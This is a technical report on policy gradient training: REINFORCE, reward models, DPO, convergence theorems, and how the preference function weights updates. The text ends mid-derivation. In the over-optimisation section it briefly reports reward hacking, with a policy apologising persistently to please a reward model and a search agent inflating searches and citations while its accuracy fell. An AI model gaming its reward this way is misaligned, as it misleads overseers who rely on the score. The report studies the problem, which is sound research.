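# Over-optimisation and local optima in policy gradient training, and the effect of the preference function

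## Two ways a trained policy can end up poor

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs, whereas supervised learning gives it correct examples to copy. Researchers call the model a policy. Given an input, it assigns a probability to every possible output. For a routing program, the input is a list of addresses and the outputs are the orders in which a van could visit them. For a chatbot, the input is a prompt and the outputs are the possible replies.

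Training can produce a poor policy in two ways. The policy may stop improving on the score used to train it, or it may keep improving on that score after the score has stopped reflecting the quality it is meant to measure. Telling these apart requires some background, starting with how a score changes a policy.

### Sampling and REINFORCE

A realistic policy has too many possible outputs to list. For example, a round trip through 100 cities allows about 5 × 10^155 tours. The policy therefore builds an output step by step, choosing the next city or the next fragment of a word, and the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Sampling means drawing each step at random according to those probabilities, so two samples for the same input usually differ. We write $\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ (the adjustable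 numbers in its network) gives output $\tau$ on input $x$, and $r(x,\tau)$ for the score of that output.

Policy gradient methods sample some outputs and shift probability towards those that scored better. The simplest of them is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. Let $J$ be the average score of the policy's samples on input $x$. The update follows

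$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,\tau) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\big].$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes $\tau$ more probable. The first factor, the score minus a baseline $b(x)$, is the advantage. It sets how far to move in that direction and whether to move forwards or backwards. The formula follows from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. The average score is a sum of probability times score over all outputs, and the identity lets us write its gradient as an average over the policy's own samples. A few dozen samples then give a usable estimate of the gradient, even though the full sum is too large to compute.

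Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all outputs sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and multiplying that sum by any constant still gives zero. The baseline does reduce noise. A common choice is the average score of the outputs sampled for the same input. If three sampled tours have lengths 7.8, 8.0 and 8.2, and the score is minus the length, the advantages are +0.2, 0 and −0.2.

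### Scores learned from comparisons

Tour length is an exact score: a program computes it from the objective itself. No formula gives the helpfulness of an answer. Developers instead show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and fit a reward model, a network that predicts a score for any answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe. It assumes that the probability of preferring the first output depends only on the difference between the two scores:

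$$p(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = f(r_1 - r_2), \qquad f(d) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and the probability never exceeds 1, however large the difference. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

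The logistic curve is one possible preference function $f$. The Thurstone model uses the cumulative normal curve instead. The exponential function $e^d$ grows without limit, so it cannot be a probability, but a programmer can still use it in the training formula.

Once the reward model exists, the policy trains on its scores, usually with a penalty for straying from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

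$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If the trained policy always gives an output that the starting policy gave once in a hundred samples, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. The penalty is $\beta$ times the divergence. Rafailov and colleagues include it because the reward model is accurate only near the outputs it was trained on, and because without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The penalty has become less common as developers have turned to rewards that a program can verify, and according to Lambert many set-ups for training reasoning models omit it.

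An entropy bonus discourages the policy from concentrating its probability on a few outputs, whereas a KL penalty holds it near a particular starting point. The bonus adds $\alpha H(\pi)$ to the objective, where the entropy $H(\pi) = -\sum_\tau \pi(\tau \mid x) \log \pi(\tau \mid x)$ is large when the policy spreads its probability widely and zero when one output has all of it. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the bonus is a special case of a KL penalty in which the reference policy gives every output the same probability.

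### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It rests on the fact that the penalised objective has a known solution. The entropy-bonus version is the easier one to follow. Its best policy gives each output a probability proportional to the exponential of its score:

$$\pi^*(\tau \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,\tau)/\alpha}}{Z(x)}, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad r(x,\tau) = \alpha \log \pi^*(\tau \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x).$$

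$Z(x)$ is a sum over all outputs and hopeless to compute. But it depends only on the input, so it is the same constant for any two outputs a person might compare, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a preference in terms of the policy alone:

$$p(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = f\big(\alpha[\log \pi_\theta(\tau_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau_2 \mid x)]\big).$$

Training maximises the logarithm of this quantity over the recorded comparisons. With $\alpha = 1$ and the Bradley-Terry function, a policy that gives one tour a probability of 2% and another 1% implies a two-thirds chance that the first is better. If a recorded comparison favours the first tour, training raises its probability and lowers the other's. DPO proper starts from the KL penalty, so $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ replaces $\log \pi_\theta$ and $\beta$ replaces $\alpha$. In either version,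 the identity between score and log-probability holds at the optimum. During training, $\alpha \log \pi_\theta$ is only the score that the current policy implies, and it may be badly wrong.

DPO originally used fixed datasets of human judgements. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to routing and scheduling, where solutions can be scored exactly. Its method samples several solutions from the current policy, scores them, and keeps only which solution in each pair is better. No human judgements are involved, but the training formula still depends on a preference function that someone has to choose.

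### Premature convergence and over-optimisation

Premature convergence means that a policy settles on an output that is not the best even by its own training signal. Williams described a simple case in which a policy chooses between two outputs, A with score 2 and B with score 1, and training uses no baseline. Because both scores are positive, every sample of B makes B more probable. The updates favour A on average, but an unlucky early run of Bs can make A so rare that the policy may never recover. With a baseline of 1.5, sampling B makes B less probable, so every update favours A.

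Larger policies can't be fixed as easily. Pan and colleagues attribute the problem to shrinking advantages. They argue that as a routing policy improves, its sampled tours become nearly equal in length, so the differences that drive REINFORCE shrink and the policy "struggles to escape local optima". This explanation may be wrong even where the observation is right.

Over-optimisation can happen only when the training score differs from true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the term for optimising a learned proxy so much that performance on the true objective gets worse. It connects this with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Typically, quality rises with the score at first, then falls as the score keeps rising. A reward model learns from comparisons between an earlier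 policy's outputs, and training moves the new policy towards outputs that those comparisons never covered. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats over-optimisation as a distribution shift problem.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, and the training run collapsed. Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent earned points for searching a lot, for citations that looked well grounded and for correct formatting. Its training score stood at about 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

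Lambert stresses that over-optimisation is also distinct from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy may score very well on new inputs too, but the measure doesn't accurately reflect the quality of its outputs.

| | Premature convergence | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | Levels off below what is attainable | Keeps rising |
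| True quality | Levels off too, if the score is sound | Rises at first, then falls |
| More training of the same kind | Changes little | Makes the policy worse |
| Remedies that could work | More exploration, better samples, a different weighting of updates | A better score, earlier stopping, a tighter limit on distance from the start |

Some of these remedies can help with one problem but worsen the other. A stronger optimiser may free a stuck policy, but it will also exploit a flawed reward model sooner. The two problems also require different evidence. A training curve can show that the score has levelled off, but not that a better policy exists. It can never reveal over-optimisation, because the curve looks normal throughout, so detecting it requires a separate measure of quality.

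### Local optima and plateaus

Premature convergence can occur at a local optimum or on a plateau, though writers often attribute it to a local optimum. At a local optimum, no small change to the parameters improves the policy, although a distant policy is better. Reaching that policy in small steps would mean making the current one worse first. On a plateau, small changes would help, but the gradient is so weak that training barely moves. Further training can still improve the policy, but it may take a very long time.

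Plateaus arise easily in the softmax policies considered here, which turn a network's raw outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives the gradient for a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each action. In a one-step problem, the slope for each action is its probability multiplied by its advantage. If the best action has an advantage of 1 and a probability of one in a million, the slope is one millionth, so an update raises that action's parameter only slightly. *Ray Interference* (2019) measures the flatness of a plateau by the rate of improvement $\epsilon$ at its slowest point, and finds that the delay grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$.

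Such a policy can look stuck without being at a local optimum. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that softmax objectives generally have no stationary points, meaning parameter settings where the gradient is exactly zero. Williams's unlucky policy is an example. Its average score is linear in the probability of A, so there is no local optimum along the way. Chance made A rare, and the policy stays poor because it seldom tries A.

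Genuine local optima can arise when the policy has too few parameters to set the probabilities of its outputs independently, so that raising one also changes others. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) attributes local optima to this kind of restriction and plateaus to softmax saturation, in which a few outputs hold nearly all the probability.

A local optimum and a plateau look the same on a training curve, and finding a remedy that works may not reveal which one the policy was stuck on. Pan and colleagues improved trained policies further using tours refined by a local search program, and they describe this as helping the policy escape local optima. Better examples would help a policy on a plateau just as well, because they supply good outputs that the policy almost never samples itself.

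"Over-optimised to a local optimum" therefore combines claims that need separate evidence. "Over-optimised" implies that training pushed the score too far and quality suffered, while "local optimum" implies that training could not push the score far enough. "Local optimum" also implies a particular shape for the objective, which a flat curve does not establish. A policy can have both problems, for example if it gets stuck on a mediocre output under a mistaken reward model. The two are easy to confuse because either can look like a repetitive policy that is not very good. But a reader cannot tell from the phrase alone whether to train harder or stop.

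### What an exact score rules out

Problems with exact scores make a poor policy easier to diagnose because they rule out over-optimisation of a proxy. If the aim is the shortest tour, for example, tour length measures it exactly. A poor policy then has three possible causes: the optimisation stalled, the network lacks the capacity to represent a better policy, or the policy does well on its training inputs but generalises badly to others. Training the same network by two methods holds capacity fixed, and comparing results on familiar and fresh inputs exposes poor generalisation.

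The score must exactly measure the actual objective. Distance is a flawed proxy for a haulier who cares about time, however precisely a program computes it. In benchmark problems, distance is the objective by definition. Language tasks with checkable answers come close to this, although a correct final answer may follow from bad reasoning.

### The question in two parts

One part of this report covers whether either failure is general to policy gradient methods. The evidence on premature convergence comes from theorems about softmax policies and from experiments in routing, scheduling, other search problems and language tasks with checkable answers. Studying over-optimisation requires experiments in which the training score is a proxy and a better judge is also available, as well as a comparison with methods that use no policy gradient. Gao and colleagues included one such method, which draws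 many outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) extends the comparison to revised prompts.

The other part concerns how the preference function changes the outcome. The formulas show how each function affects the size of an update, and experiments that change only the function show whether the difference matters in practice. Pan and colleagues report that the exponential function avoids poor local optima better than Bradley-Terry on larger or harder problems. Their scores are exact, so the remark concerns premature convergence. The effect of an unbounded function when the score comes from a fallible reward model needs separate evidence.

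## Do policy gradients get stuck in theory?

Several theorems address whether policy gradient training reaches the best policy when the score is fixed and correct, so they apply only to premature convergence. Most of them are about a tabular softmax policy, which is much simpler than a neural network. It has one free parameter (a logit) for every action in every situation, so its parameters can be laid out in a table.

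The simplest problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which the policy repeatedly chooses among the same few actions, each with its own average score. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action also leads to a new state with its own choices. A routing problem is an MDP if we treat each partial tour as a state and each unvisited city as an action.

### Exact gradients

The average score is not a concave function of the logits, so until recently researchers generally assumed that gradient ascent might stop at a suboptimal local maximum. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* ruled this out for tabular softmax policies when the gradient is calculated exactly instead of estimated from samples. If the step size is small enough and every state has some chance of being the starting state, the expected score from each state approaches the best possible.

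The proof works by contradiction. A small step never lowers the expected score from any state, so each score must level off. If one levelled off too low, some action in that state would still have a positive advantage, and the gradient could approach zero only if that action's probability did too. That would require some logit to grow without limit in magnitude. The rest of the proof derives a contradiction from that divergence and the update rule.

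This theorem gives no speed. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied one. For a bandit with scores between 0 and 1, they showed that the policy's average score $J$ falls short of the best action's score by at most $5/(c^2 t)$ after $t$ steps. Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action $a^*$ has at any time during training. The bound rests on an inequality for the length of the gradient:

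$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert \;\ge\; \pi_\theta(a^*)\,\big(r(a^*) - J\big).$$

The right-hand side is zero only if the policy is already optimal or the best action has zero probability. A softmax with finite logits never gives an action zero probability, so the objective has no local optimum where training could stop. But the gradient can be tiny when the best action is rare, because of the factor $\pi_\theta(a^*)$. If training starts with equal probabilities for all $K$ actions, $c$ is at least $1/K$ and the bound becomes $5K^2/t$. The same paper proves that the gap can't shrink faster than $1/t$ in the long run, so a better proof could improve only the constant.

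A neural policy does not meet these assumptions, because it has no separate logit for each output and nobody can compute its exact gradient. Even for a policy with a separate logit for each complete tour, the bound would be useless, because 100 cities have 5 × 10^155 tours and $5K^2/t$ falls below 1 only after about 10^312 steps. The theorem is more useful for diagnosis. Since the softmax objective has no local optima in the simplest case, a poor result in a larger system needs another explanation, such as slow progress, sampling or shared parameters.

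### A plateau with three actions

In one example, a policy with three actions, A, B and C, starts with nearly all its probability on the second-best one. Its average score is 0.892, and the gradient for each logit is that action's probability times its advantage.

| Action | Score | Probability | Advantage | Gradient of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.00108 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.00784 |
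| C | 0 | 0.01 | −0.892 | −0.00892 |

A has by far the largest advantage, but its probability of 0.01 shrinks the gradient on its logit, so B's logit rises seven times as fast. Because the probabilities must sum to one, A's probability falls even though its logit rises.

This is a plateau and not a local optimum, because a small change would improve the policy. The gradient for A's logit is positive, so raising that logit alone would increase the average score. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A would increase it by 0.001. Gradient ascent does raise A's logit, but it raises B's more.

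A recovers because of what happens to C. B has a positive advantage only while C holds the average below 0.9. C loses probability fastest, so the average climbs towards 0.9 and B's advantage fades, whereas A's stays near 0.1. For three actions, Mei and colleagues worked out when the best action's probability stops falling. It rises for good once

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(C)} \;\ge\; \frac{r(B)-r(C)}{2\,(r(A)-r(B))},$$

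which is 4.5 here. At the step size of 2/5 used in their analysis, A's probability falls to a little under 0.6% after about 1,200 steps and overtakes B's only after about 5,000. For the first 4,800 or so of those steps, the average score stays between 0.89 and 0.91. Anyone watching the training curve would reasonably conclude that the run had converged.

Their own simulation had three actions, with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, it took more than 7,000 steps to escape the second-best action. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that this sensitivity to the starting point affects any average score optimised through a softmax. They propose replacing the softmax with another function, the escort mapping.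 *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) studies convergence rates for another family of replacements.

Neural policies usually have a softmax output too, so they can face the same slowdown, and a good answer to a hard question may well start with a low probability. But these policies share parameters across inputs, so updates from other inputs may raise that probability or lower it further, and the tabular analysis doesn't show which. Training on comparisons would also weight the three actions differently, because it uses only the order of their scores.

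An entropy bonus shortens the plateau. Mei and colleagues proved that, with the bonus and exact gradients, the policy converges exponentially fast, but to the optimum of reward plus bonus rather than of reward alone. With a bonus weight of $\alpha = 0.1$, the final policy in the example would choose A only 73% of the time and B 27%. They therefore suggest training with the bonus first and then switching it off.

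The natural policy gradient also avoids the plateau, by rescaling the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For a tabular softmax bandit, the update adds $\eta\, r(a)$ to each action's logit, where $\eta$ is the step size. A's logit then gains 0.1$\eta$ on B's at every step, however rare A is. At the same step size of 2/5, A overtakes B after about 115 steps instead of 5,000.

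### Long chains of decisions

Plateaus can compound when one decision depends on another. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed an MDP to demonstrate this. Their policy is tabular and has exact gradients. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions, training is equally likely to begin in any state, and no state has more than three actions. Even so, reducing the average gap to 0.07 takes at least

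$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}} \text{ steps.}$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes a score count for less the later it arrives, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The theorem requires $\gamma$ above 0.96 and a large number of states.

The main states form a chain. In each one, the policy can stop and receive about half a point, or continue down the chain, which gives nothing immediately but nearly a full point at the end. A third action also gives about half a point and usually stops, but it occasionally jumps ahead. Continuing is always the optimal action, but it is worthwhile only if the policy also chooses well later in the chain. Early in training the policy doesn't, so continuing has a negative advantage and training makes it less likely.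 By the time the later choices have improved, continuing is so unlikely that its probability takes a very long time to recover.

Each state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places nearer the end. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the next three in that sequence take 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. There is still no local optimum, since the earlier convergence theorem covers this MDP. The overview *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) concludes that the method is certain to reach the optimum, but may take more than exponential time just to reduce the gap to a constant. The natural policy gradient with exact gradients avoids this because the number of steps it needs doesn't grow with the number of states.

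*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* gives a simpler example of flatness. Training always starts at one end of a chain of states, and the reward is at the other. The parameters here are the action probabilities themselves. If the forward action has a probability below 1/4 in every state and the chain is long enough, the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$, where $H$ sets the length of the chain. For $H = 600$ that is less than $10^{-71}$, although the policy is far from optimal. A method that relied on samples would almost certainly estimate a gradient of zero, because none of its samples would reach the reward.

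Policy gradients can get stuck if training never visits some state. Mei and colleagues proved this with an MDP made of separate bandits. If one bandit never appears in training, the gradient for its logits is zero, so the policy there doesn't change. Neural policies are routinely trained without visiting every state, since no training set contains every possible prompt or map. They depend on shared parameters to carry improvements over to the inputs that training omitted.

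Li and colleagues designed their MDP to be hard, and nothing shows that routing or language tasks resemble it. Routing programs also usually score a finished tour without discounting, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. In practice, though, as in their MDP, an early choice often looks good only once the policy can complete the rest of the solution well.

### What sampling changes

When gradients are sampled, a few early draws of a poor action can make the policy more likely to draw it again, as in Williams's two-action example. Exact gradients rule out this failure, which Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*.

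The policy can remain stuck forever only if the alternatives become rare quickly enough. Suppose the chance of drawing anything other than B is 1/2 at first and halves after each draw of B. The probability of drawing B forever is then 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29%. If the chance instead falls more slowly, from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which shrinks to zero, so the policy is certain to draw another action eventually.

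A sampled natural policy gradient without a baseline can produce the exponential decline. Its update divides the sampled action's score by that action's probability, to compensate for rare actions being sampled less often. When every score is positive, each draw therefore raises the sampled action's logit by at least $\eta$ times its score, and this increase doesn't shrink as the action becomes dominant. Chung and colleagues tested a bandit with scores of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, which makes both advantages positive. With 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the share that settled on the worse action rose from 5% at the smallest step size to 14% and then 22% at the largest.

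The plain policy gradient behaves differently because its update contains the factor $1-\pi(a)$ for the sampled action. Sampling an action that already has nearly all the probability therefore changes the policy very little, so the probabilities of the other actions shrink slowly. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compared the plain method with the natural gradient and with a normalised one, which divides the gradient by its length.

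| Method | Exact gradients | Sampled gradients without a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax policy gradient | Gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t | Converges in probability |
| Natural policy gradient | Gap shrinks exponentially | Can settle permanently on any action |
| Normalised policy gradient | Gap shrinks exponentially | Can settle permanently on any action |

Convergence in probability means that the chance of falling short of the best policy by any fixed amount shrinks to zero. The two methods that are faster with exact gradients are the ones that can fail with sampled gradients. The 2021 paper also proves that algorithms that learn only from their current policy's samples can reach the best policy with probability one, but any that converge faster than $1/t$ must have some chance of failing.

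The proofs cover tabular policies, and the results in the table assume scores without noise. Routing meets the noise condition because a given tour always has the same length. But the failure results don't transfer directly to methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that researchers often interpret as a form of natural policy gradient. In practice, PPO uses a baseline and limits the size of its updates. Chung and colleagues also observed that the plain method, despite its guarantee, could remain near a poor policy for a long time with a negative baseline.

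### What baselines change

Researchers usually subtract a baseline to reduce noise. Chung and colleagues tested whether that explains its effect, using a natural policy gradient on a bandit with scores of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy started with only 0.6% of its probability on the best action and 88% on the worst. They compared the baseline that minimises noise with two others, half a point above and half a point below it, which produce equally noisy gradients. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some runs with each of the other two settled on the second-best.

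The outcomes differ because the baseline sets the signs of the advantages. With a baseline below 0.7, the second-best action has a positive advantage, so each time it is drawn it becomes more probable. With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, its advantage is negative, and every draw helps the best action. Williams's baseline of 1.5 works for the same reason. Chung and colleagues proved that for this three-action bandit the least noisy baseline can lead to the wrong action, while a noisier one between the top two scores reaches the best action with probability one. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing the top two scores, which a program searching for the best tour doesn't know.

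The average score is a more practical baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that it keeps the sampled natural policy gradient from getting stuck in bandits and finite MDPs. As the policy concentrates on a poor action, the policy's average score approaches that action's score. The action's advantage then approaches zero, so further draws barely change its probability. The probabilities of the other actions fall no faster than $1/t$, so the policy keeps sampling them. The gradient estimates can be arbitrarily noisy with or without the baseline, so noise reduction can't explain why the baseline helps.

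This result complicates Pan and colleagues' account of routing. They attribute stagnation to shrinking advantages, but in a bandit the same shrinkage prevents the policy from committing to a poor action. Shrinking advantages can therefore both slow progress and protect exploration. Scaling the updates back up could restore speed but also bring back the risk of committing to a poor action, as happens with the normalised gradient.

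The fix requires the baseline to be the policy's true average score, and when scores are noisy, the step size must also depend on the true mean scores. Neural network training estimates the average from a few samples and generally sets the step size in advance, so it only approximates the theorem's conditions.

Experiments with several states show a similar pattern. Chung and colleagues placed an agent in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the nearer rooms and 1 in the farthest. When they set the baseline one point below the value that gives the least noise, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal in the time allowed. With higher baselines, the policy stayed more varied and earned more reward, although it did not fully converge to the best route.

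Sampling from a separate policy removes the feedback loop. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural policy gradient then converges in probability with any bounded baseline, as long as every action keeps a large enough chance of being drawn. That chance may decline over time, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the update must correct for the difference between the two policies. A sampler can give each choice of the next city a useful minimum probability, but it cannot do this for each of 10^155 tours, so a particular good tour may still be extremely rare.

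A related method trains a policy on its own outputs, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves that this method reaches the best action in softmax bandits from any finite starting logits, and that data from another policy can speed it up under certain conditions. The proof assumes a single best action and infinitely many samples, so it doesn't show that a finite run avoids a plateau.

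Researchers have also strengthened the guarantee for the plain method with sampled gradients. *Small Steps No More* (2024), by Mei and co-authors, extends global convergence to arbitrary learning rates, so a large step size alone doesn't rule out eventual success. Lattimore's *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) cites it alongside an earlier paper by Mei and co-authors, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2023). These results are for bandits, which have a single state, and eventual success can take a long time. Other recent work, such as *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), also studies regret, the total score lost by not choosing the best action from the start.

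### Shared parameters and real local optima

Even with exact gradients, a local optimum can appear when actions share parameters. Suppose there are three actions (left, middle and right) with scores of 1, 0 and 0.9. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and the three probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $1$ and $e^{\theta}$, so the probability of middle always lies between the other two. The policy almost always selects left when $\theta$ is large and negative, and right when it is large and positive.

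At $\theta = 1$, the policy chooses right about 67% of the time and its average score is 0.69. Gradient ascent increases $\theta$, and the average climbs towards 0.9. Reaching left would mean decreasing $\theta$ through a region where the policy often chooses middle and the average drops to about 0.63. In the limit where the policy always chooses right, every small move back towards left lowers the average. A tabular policy would not get trapped this way, because it could shift probability from right to left without making middle more likely.

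Theorists have often measured the limits of a restricted model by its approximation error, which is how closely the model can fit the scores. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* bounds the final gap for the natural policy gradient with a term that grows with this error and doesn't shrink with further training. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) argues that approximation error is the wrong measure. It studies bandits in which each action's logit is a weighted sum of that action's features. The example is one such bandit, with features of −1, 0 and 1 for left, middle and right.

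The paper finds that the natural policy gradient reaches the best action from any start if and only if the best fit to the scores that the features allow still ranks that action first. In the example, the best fit gives left 0.05, middle 0 and right −0.05. This is off by 0.95 on two of the three scores, but it still ranks left, the best action, first. The natural policy gradient therefore reaches left from any start, while the plain gradient can end at right.

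For the plain gradient, it is enough that the features can reproduce the full ranking of the scores and satisfy a further technical condition. With one feature, there is a short explanation of why the order matters more than the size. The slope of the average score is the covariance between score and feature under the current policy:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\theta}\big(r(a), \phi(a)\big).$$

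If scores and features rank the actions in the same order, this covariance is positive for every value of $\theta$. This holds for features of 1, 0.2 and 0 with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0, even though the gap between the top two actions is 0.8 in the features and only 0.1 in the scores. In the left-right example, no value of $\theta$ can rank left first, right second and middle last, so the slope changes sign and creates the trap.

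These theorems do not cover neural policies, because a network's features change during training and it handles many inputs at once. A large network may be flexible enough to avoid such a conflict on its training examples, but nobody can confirm this by checking the ranking of 10^155 tours. The ordering condition also concerns what the model can represent, regardless of the training signal, so by itself it gives no reason to expect comparisons to work better than scores.

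## How the preference function sets the size of each update

Training on comparisons discards the size of each score difference, so a tour that is one metre shorter than its rival counts the same as one that is a kilometre shorter. The preference function then determines how far each comparison moves the policy.

### The update weight

Suppose training compares a winner $\tau_w$ with a loser $\tau_l$ for the same input. The current policy implies a score difference of

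$$d = \alpha\,[\log \pi_\theta(\tau_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau_l \mid x)],$$

and training increases $\log f(d)$. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \log f(d) = \alpha\,\frac{f'(d)}{f(d)}\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. The update weight, $f'(d)/f(d)$, depends on how the policy currently ranks the two outputs. The true scores affect the update only by determining which output won. A negative $d$ means the policy still gives the loser the higher probability.

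| Preference function | Update weight | d = −2 | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | $1-\sigma(d)$ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Thurstone | normal density ÷ cumulative normal | 2.37 | 0.80 | 0.055 | about 0 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bradley-Terry and Thurstone both concentrate training on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. Thurstone does so more sharply because its weight keeps growing as the mistake gets worse, whereas the Bradley-Terry weight never exceeds 1. The exponential function is its own derivative, so its weight is always 1, and pairs that the policy already ranks correctly count as much as pairs it ranks wrongly.

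How much these differences matter depends on $\alpha$. Pan and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry function with $\alpha = 0.05$ for tours of 100 cities. If the winner is 100 times as probable as the loser, $d$ is 0.23 and the weight is 0.44. If the loser is 100 times as probable, the weight is 0.56. For such pairs, Bradley-Terry gives almost the same updates as the exponential function, but half the size. Reaching $d = 2$ would take a probability ratio of $e^{40}$, which happens if the winner's probability is about 1.5 times the loser's at each of 100 steps.

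The Plackett-Luce function extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to full rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best output from the whole set, then the best of the remainder, and so on. Each choice is a softmax over the outputs still available:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \succ \dots \succ \tau_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\hat r(\tau_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{\hat r(\tau_j)}}, \qquad \hat r(\tau) = \alpha \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x).$$

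Plackett-Luce is equivalent to Bradley-Terry for two outputs, but distributes the update differently for more. If three outputs are equally probable, it gives the log-probabilities of the best, middle and worst weights of 2/3, 1/6 and −5/6, before multiplying by $\alpha$. Bradley-Terry on all three pairs would give 1, 0 and −1. With 100 equally probable outputs, Plackett-Luce gives the best a weight of 0.99 and the worst −4.19, so early updates put more weight on suppressing the worst output than on raising the best. Its weights also shrink once the policy ranks the outputs correctly and by wide margins.

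### The exponential function as REINFORCE

For the exponential function, $\log f(d) = \log e^d = d$. The loss for one comparison is therefore

$$-\alpha\,[\log \pi_\theta(\tau_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau_l \mid x)],$$

which is linear in the log-probabilities. The code that Pan and colleagues published uses this shortcut. For Bradley-Terry it takes the logarithm of a sigmoid, but for the exponential function it simply multiplies the log-probability difference by $\alpha$.

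Suppose the policy samples $N$ outputs for an input and training compares every pair. Output $i$ beats $W_i$ of the others and loses to $L_i$. Its log-probability enters the sum once with a plus sign for each win and once with a minus sign for each loss, so the gradient is

$$\frac{\alpha}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_i - L_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid x).$$

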